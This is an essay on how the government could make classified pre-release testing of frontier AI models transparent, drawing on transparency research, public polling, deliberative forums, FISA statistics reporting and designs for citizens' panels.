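The public can debate much of the policy on classified AI testing without seeing any test questions. Suppose the head of IT at a small hospital thinks hospitals should receive covered models sooner. She needs to know the rule for choosing trusted partners. She also needs to know the government's aims, because she can't argue that a policy is failing until officials have explained what it is for. A record of past decisions would let her check whether officials follow their own rule. A list of their errors would help her judge how much weight a designation deserves, and written dissents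 would show her which parts of the policy experts disagree about.

Test material serves a different purpose, which is to check whether the benchmark measures hacking skill at all. Few members of the public could do that even if the NSA published everything. The two purposes overlap, though, because a list of decisions won't change the mind of someone who doubts that frontier models are dangerous and wants to see one break into something. He has to rely on published tests, such as UK AISI's, or on a cleared reviewer whom he has independent reason to believe.

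### Whether openness creates trust

The evidence that openness builds trust in government is weak, although people who campaign for openness often promise that it will. *25 Years of Transparency Research* (Cucciniello et al., 2017) reviewed 187 publications from 1990 to 2015 and concluded that transparency is effective at increasing participation, improving financial management and reducing corruption, but less effective at creating trust and legitimacy.

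Transparency has only a small effect even on corruption. Chen and Ganapati (2023), in *Do transparency mechanisms reduce government corruption?*, pooled the existing studies and found a bigger effect on subjective measures of corruption than on objective ones. *Is Transparency the Best Disinfectant?* (2018), an earlier meta-analysis of 56 studies, found substantially larger effects from open budgets and online information than from legal measures such as freedom of information laws. If that carries over to AI testing, a regular report would do more good than a right to request documents.

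Surveys often show that people who think their government is open also trust it more. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Ripamonti points out that many of these studies measure openness and trust using the same source, which can inflate the link. Someone who likes the government may rate it highly on everything. Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide what information each participant sees, and their results are less encouraging.

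*Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two survey experiments in which some American adults were told about the Freedom of Information Act or open government data. They trusted government agencies no more than the control group did, or even slightly less. *Transparency and trust* covers three experiments on online disclosure and calls transparency a "hygiene factor". Transparency didn't raise trust, but people who were disappointed with how open the government was could end up trusting it less.

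The effect of transparency also depends on what readers already know and how trusting they are. In the online experiment in *Transparency and Trust in Government*, participants who knew little about the subject thought a government body was less competent when it disclosed little. Among these participants, high transparency improved distrustful people's opinion of the body's intentions but made no difference to those already inclined to trust.

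Jenny de Fine Licht, Daniel Naurin and colleagues ran the experiment most useful for a classified review, published in the journal *Governance* in 2014. They gave people short accounts of school decisions and varied how open the process was. Decision-makers could win acceptance by carefully justifying, afterwards, decisions made behind closed doors. Opening up the process itself increased acceptance further only when the decision-makers' behavior came close to the ideal of deliberative democracy. The cases were imaginary, and school disputes have much lower stakes than AI security, but the results suggest that the NSA could keep its meetings secret and still gain a good deal of legitimacy by publishing its reasons.

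A good report should help people trust an agency as much as its competence warrants, so higher trust is the wrong target. If the NSA regularly mis-scored models and admitted it, people ought to trust its designations less. A study that averaged results across competent and careless agencies could find no effect, because gains in trust for some could offset losses for others.

### What Americans tell pollsters

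Quinnipiac University polled 1,202 American adults in late September 2026. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and 91% thought it very or somewhat important for the country to set guardrails for AI.

Politicians do little better. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported on a poll of 2,140 adults from the same week. Only 31% approved of how Trump was dealing with AI, and 39% thought neither party could be trusted to handle it well. In May, two-thirds of 2,064 adults doubted that government policy would make sure people use AI appropriately, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Yet in a September survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), respondents wanted companies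 and the government to manage AI together.

Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that independent experts were the most trusted choice to regulate AI. Asked to pick the three bodies they would trust most, 48% of respondents included experts outside government and industry, 33% included a new federal agency, and 21% included AI companies, while 17% trusted nobody on the list. Navigator is a progressive polling project, and "independent experts" is an easy answer to like because it names no one in particular, yet more than half of respondents left it out of their three choices.

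Polls also measure how much people say they care about an issue, and AI doesn't rank high. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new group launched by Alex Bores, a failed congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters from both parties thought the public should decide the future of AI, rather than Silicon Valley billionaires, yet they ranked AI last of 13 issues. But interest is growing fast. In Navigator's October poll, 21% put AI among the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on, up from 7% the previous December.

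None of these answers settles how secret a review should be. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety before innovation and 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, but those figures don't show what people would give up when the goals conflict.

### What people think after hearing both sides

In the summer of 2025, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults short briefings and the best arguments for and against regulating AI before asking for their opinions. Experts from both sides had checked the material. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that between 59% and 69% found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. But 79% still wanted AI programs that make decisions in areas such as hiring and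 health care to pass a government test before use, compared with 81% in 2024.

The support probably persists after people hear the objections. But the question was about bias, illegality and security flaws in decision-making software, so the answers are weak evidence of what people think about classified hacking tests. The sample also came from people who had signed up to take online surveys, and only 7.9% of those invited responded.

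The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll, which adds discussion to an opinion poll. A representative group fills in a questionnaire, reads a balanced briefing, talks in small groups, questions experts and then answers the questionnaire again. A control group answers both times without taking part, so researchers can separate the effect of the discussion from that of the month's news.

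*A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll that Fishkin's laboratory, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, held in October 2025 about Colorado's law on decision-making AI. It had 202 participants from across the country and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. A random sample of 52 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the Colorado group can show only large differences. The lab used the same method for a forum on AI wearables with 319 Americans and a control group (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

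A larger forum in November 2025 brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents. Six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part, and nonprofits and academics checked the briefing. Participants preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became open to medical and financial uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completes it.

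This result is sensible, and a company could act on it. But Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists the guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Participants who thought it was too early for companies to release such agents had to raise that view unprompted.

Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, whose paper Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises, ran a similar event with a control group on AI in public decision-making. After learning about specific uses, participants were more supportive overall, which critics of AI might not expect. That may be a well-informed judgement, but it also shows how much the writer of the briefing can influence opinion.

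### An annual report on one page

Officials can reach far more people with a short report than with a forum. The following example, in which every figure is invented, assumes that Congress has passed a law limiting reviews to 30 days, with one possible extension of 21 days.

| Pre-release review in 2027 (invented figures) | |
|---|---|
| Models reviewed | 12, from 5 companies |
| Models designated as covered | 7 |
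| Length of review | Median 24 days, longest 51 |
| Extensions | 4 requested, 3 granted |
| Restrictions, by legal ground | Cyber risk under the review law: 2; export controls: 1 |
| Requests to delay a release without a legal ground | 2 |
| Appeals | 2 decided, 1 successful |
| Audits | 4 reviews, chosen at random: scoring errors in 1, no designation changed |
| Errors corrected | 2, of which 1 changed a designation |
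| Written dissents | 3 |

Above the table, officials would state the rule and its aims. Below it, they would summarise the dissents and explain any unusual number.

Nine of the twelve reviews needed no extension, so 30 days looks long enough for most models. If nine had needed an extension, Congress would have to consider allowing more time or adding testers. The two requests without a legal ground show that officials are still steering releases outside the law. A member of Congress could ask about those requests the same day.

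The lines on errors are more informative when read together. The error that the auditors found didn't change a designation, so a company probably exposed the one that did through its successful appeal. If so, companies are catching mistakes that the agency and its auditors miss, which is a good reason to let companies see their own results.

A clean audit of four of the twelve reviews is weak evidence about the other eight. If three designations were wrong, auditors who checked four reviews at random would miss all three about 25% of the time (126 of the 495 possible samples). A reader might therefore ask for more audits.

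The legal grounds should be specific. A count of restrictions for "national security" would reveal little, but Anthropic's draft bill includes a ground the public could debate. It would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The bill would also require developers to publish their test findings, which readers could compare with the government's figures.

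Readers could not tell from this page whether the tests were realistic or whether twelve models made up most of the frontier. Officials could help readers judge how much of the frontier was tested by including a count of comparable models that went on sale without a review.

### How a small number can expose a company

With only twelve models, a company can detect a competitor's unannounced submission by subtraction. Suppose the company submitted five of the models and its competitors have publicly mentioned six more reviews. The company then knows that a competitor submitted the twelfth. If only one competitor is due for a launch, the company knows whose model it is, and perhaps that the model is nearly ready.

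Reporting the single export-control restriction is also a risk. If only one company postponed a launch in 2027, journalists will link the postponement to the restriction, and they may be wrong. The company may have postponed because of a software fault, while the restriction applied to another company's model.

Officials could solve the first problem by counting each review in the report for the year in which the model goes on sale. The twelfth model would then stay out of the figures until it was public. Officials would need to limit the delay, perhaps to 18 months, so that the reports eventually included any model the government permanently kept off the market.

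Officials could reveal less by publishing the number of restrictions under each legal ground as a band, such as "1 to 4", instead of an exact number. But if they also published the exact total of three restrictions and an exact figure of two for cyber risk, anyone could work out that one restriction was made on another ground, so they would have to band all of these figures. They should report zero separately, since the public will most want to know whether there were any restrictions at all.

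Reporting the figures in bands would hide some changes from readers, such as a rise from one restriction to four. Publishing the exact figures after three years would fix that. By then the models are old and the companies have little left to protect. There is much less reason to band the counts of extensions, audits and corrected errors, because they describe how the government behaved.

### How surveillance statistics compare

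American intelligence agencies already publish figures about a secret programme. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) began publishing them in June 2014, a year after Snowden's leaks, and Congress later required some of the figures. The thirteenth edition, the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026), gives exact numbers even when they are small. For example, the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it intended to use certain surveillance information, up from two in 2024.

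The report's best feature is its explanation of unusual changes. The NSA revealed 24,487 identities of Americans and American organisations to other agencies that asked for them in 2025, up from 12,873. ODNI attributes the increase to a single report about foreign attempts to compromise critical infrastructure, an explanation that makes readers less likely to suspect a burst of snooping. ODNI also uses the same counting method each year and revises old figures when later audits find mistakes. An annual AI report could adopt all three practices.

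Figures for several years are more informative than a figure for one. The privacy board's staff described a fall after 2023 in the FBI's searches for information about Americans under one surveillance programme. *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* lists 119,383 such searches in 2022, about twice the 2023 figure. Outsiders can conclude from these figures that the FBI changed its behaviour, but not that the remaining searches were proper. Officials also choose what to count. Senators asked in 2011 how many Americans' communications the same programme collects by accident, and the government has never published an estimate.

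Most surveillance figures are in the thousands, so one extra target doesn't stand out. In a report on twelve models, each model is 8% of the total, so it stands out more. But delayed reporting suits AI testing better than it suits surveillance, because surveillance must stay hidden from its targets, perhaps for decades, while an AI company knows about its own review and usually wants to sell the model within weeks.

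Congress has used both delay and banding for companies. Under a 2015 law, a company that receives secret surveillance orders may publish the number only in bands, such as 0 to 499. It must also leave out the first order for a new product for 540 days, so that foreign targets don't learn that the product has become unsafe for them. Twitter sued for the right to publish exact numbers and lost in 2023. Bands that wide would be useless for a count of twelve models, but the 540-day rule is close to what an AI report needs.

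### A panel on which mistake is worse

Statistics let people criticise a policy after it has been carried out. A citizens' panel could let some of them influence it beforehand, if officials gave the panel a real choice. A suitable choice for ordinary people would be how to weigh the risk of missing a dangerous model against the risk of designating a fairly harmless one. Hackers can estimate how often each mistake happens, but their skill doesn't qualify them to decide which is worse.

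The panel could be asked which mistake the government should work harder to avoid, and how much money and delay it should accept to make both mistakes rarer. The NSA director would have to consider the panel's answer before setting the next year's cut-off.

The briefing could reuse the hypothetical cut-offs from the discussion of test errors. If officials lower the cut-off from three successes in ten runs to two, they will miss fewer dangerous models but designate many more of the weaker ones. The panel must also hear that 100 runs would make both errors rare, except for models close to the cut-off. Otherwise, it would weigh a trade-off that more testing could mostly remove.

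An organiser outside the executive, such as the National Academy of Sciences, could recruit participants by writing to 20,000 random addresses. If 3% of the recipients volunteered, it would have 600 people. It would draw 150 of them by lottery, balanced by age, sex, region, education and attitude to AI, and use the other 450 as the control group. The organiser should pay participants and cover child care so that people without free weekends can also take part. It should use human moderators, because some of the people most worried about AI won't join a discussion that an AI system runs.

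Over four weekends, the panel would hear from an NSA tester, a cleared auditor from outside the agency, a developer, a hospital's security chief and a critic with no clearance. A committee with members from each side would approve the written briefing. If the tester refused to answer a question because of secrecy, the auditor would say whether the answer could reasonably change somebody's mind. The organiser would publish all the questions, including the unanswered ones.

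Giving the panelists security clearances would take months and exclude many people with debts or close foreign relatives, though it would seem fairer. It would also restrict for life what the rest could say. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a more demanding body of 100 randomly chosen citizens, who would have a three-month briefing and serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions, the documents that guide how a model behaves, and companies seeking certain federal contracts would have to use one of them. The council would have real power, but few people with ordinary jobs could spend that long on it.

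The government would have 60 days to publish a reply to each recommendation, accepting it, accepting part of it or rejecting it. The reply would give reasons, name a responsible official and set a date for any action. Except in an emergency, the NSA director couldn't change the cut-off until the reply was published, but he could still reject every recommendation. Nobody elected these 150 people, so they should advise and leave the decision to officials who answer to Congress.

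### How to spot token consultation

A citizens' panel can easily become symbolic if the institution it advises has no duty to reply. Around 150 randomly selected Europeans spent three months on a panel about democracy, with AI among its topics, and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission may well take them seriously, but almost anything it does would satisfy such a vague promise.

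Governments can break stronger promises too. President Emmanuel Macron told 150 French citizens that he would pass on their climate proposals "without filter". He then rejected some, and his government weakened others. In February 2021 the citizens gave the government an average grade of 3.3 out of 10 for how far it had taken their proposals into account. An American panel should also meet again to grade the government's response to its proposals.

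Officials could also publish the cut-off they prefer before the panel meets. If the panel agrees with them, that reveals little about its influence. But if five panels in a row disagree and officials adopt their original preference every time, the exercise isn't influencing their decisions. The reply should mark which accepted recommendations were already government policy. If a government accepts 14 of 20 recommendations but 12 of those 14 were in last year's plan, it has accepted only two new ones.

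The published list of questions would show if the panel had been poorly briefed. If experts refused to answer 40 of 80 questions, the panel was working with too little information, and the outside auditor could check whether the refusals were justified. Readers could also check whether the NSA bought the equipment for next year's tests before the panel's first weekend. If it did, officials had probably already decided how many runs to do.
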